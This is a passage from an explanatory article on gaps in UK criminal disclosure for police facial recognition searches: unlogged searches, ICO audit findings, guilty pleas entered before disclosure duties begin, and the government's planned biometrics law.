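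A schedule can list only what police recorded, so the generous British disclosure test does little to help a defendant if nobody recorded the search. The inspectors found that officers were not always logging their searches, CaraComp reports, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. The UK's data protection regulator had found similar weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator's audits found better compliance for live cameras than for searches on recorded images, and that police needed clearer records of what personal information they used and where it came from.

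Guilty pleas also weaken disclosure, because the main statutory duty begins after a defendant pleads not guilty in a magistrates' court or the case goes to the Crown Court. A defendant who pleads guilty at the first opportunity usually gets a third off his sentence. Prosecutors have some earlier duties under the common law, but a defendant in a minor case can easily plead guilty before anyone has prepared a disclosure schedule.

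The inspectors complained that the law "hasn't kept up" with the technology and that no comprehensive statute governs its use. A week earlier, on 4 November, the government had announced that it intends to pass one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police, and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could find that a force keeps poor records and order it to improve. But a defendant needs the record of a particular search before she enters a plea, and the surest way to give her that would be for the new law to require police to log every search and to tell anyone they charge after a search that it took place.
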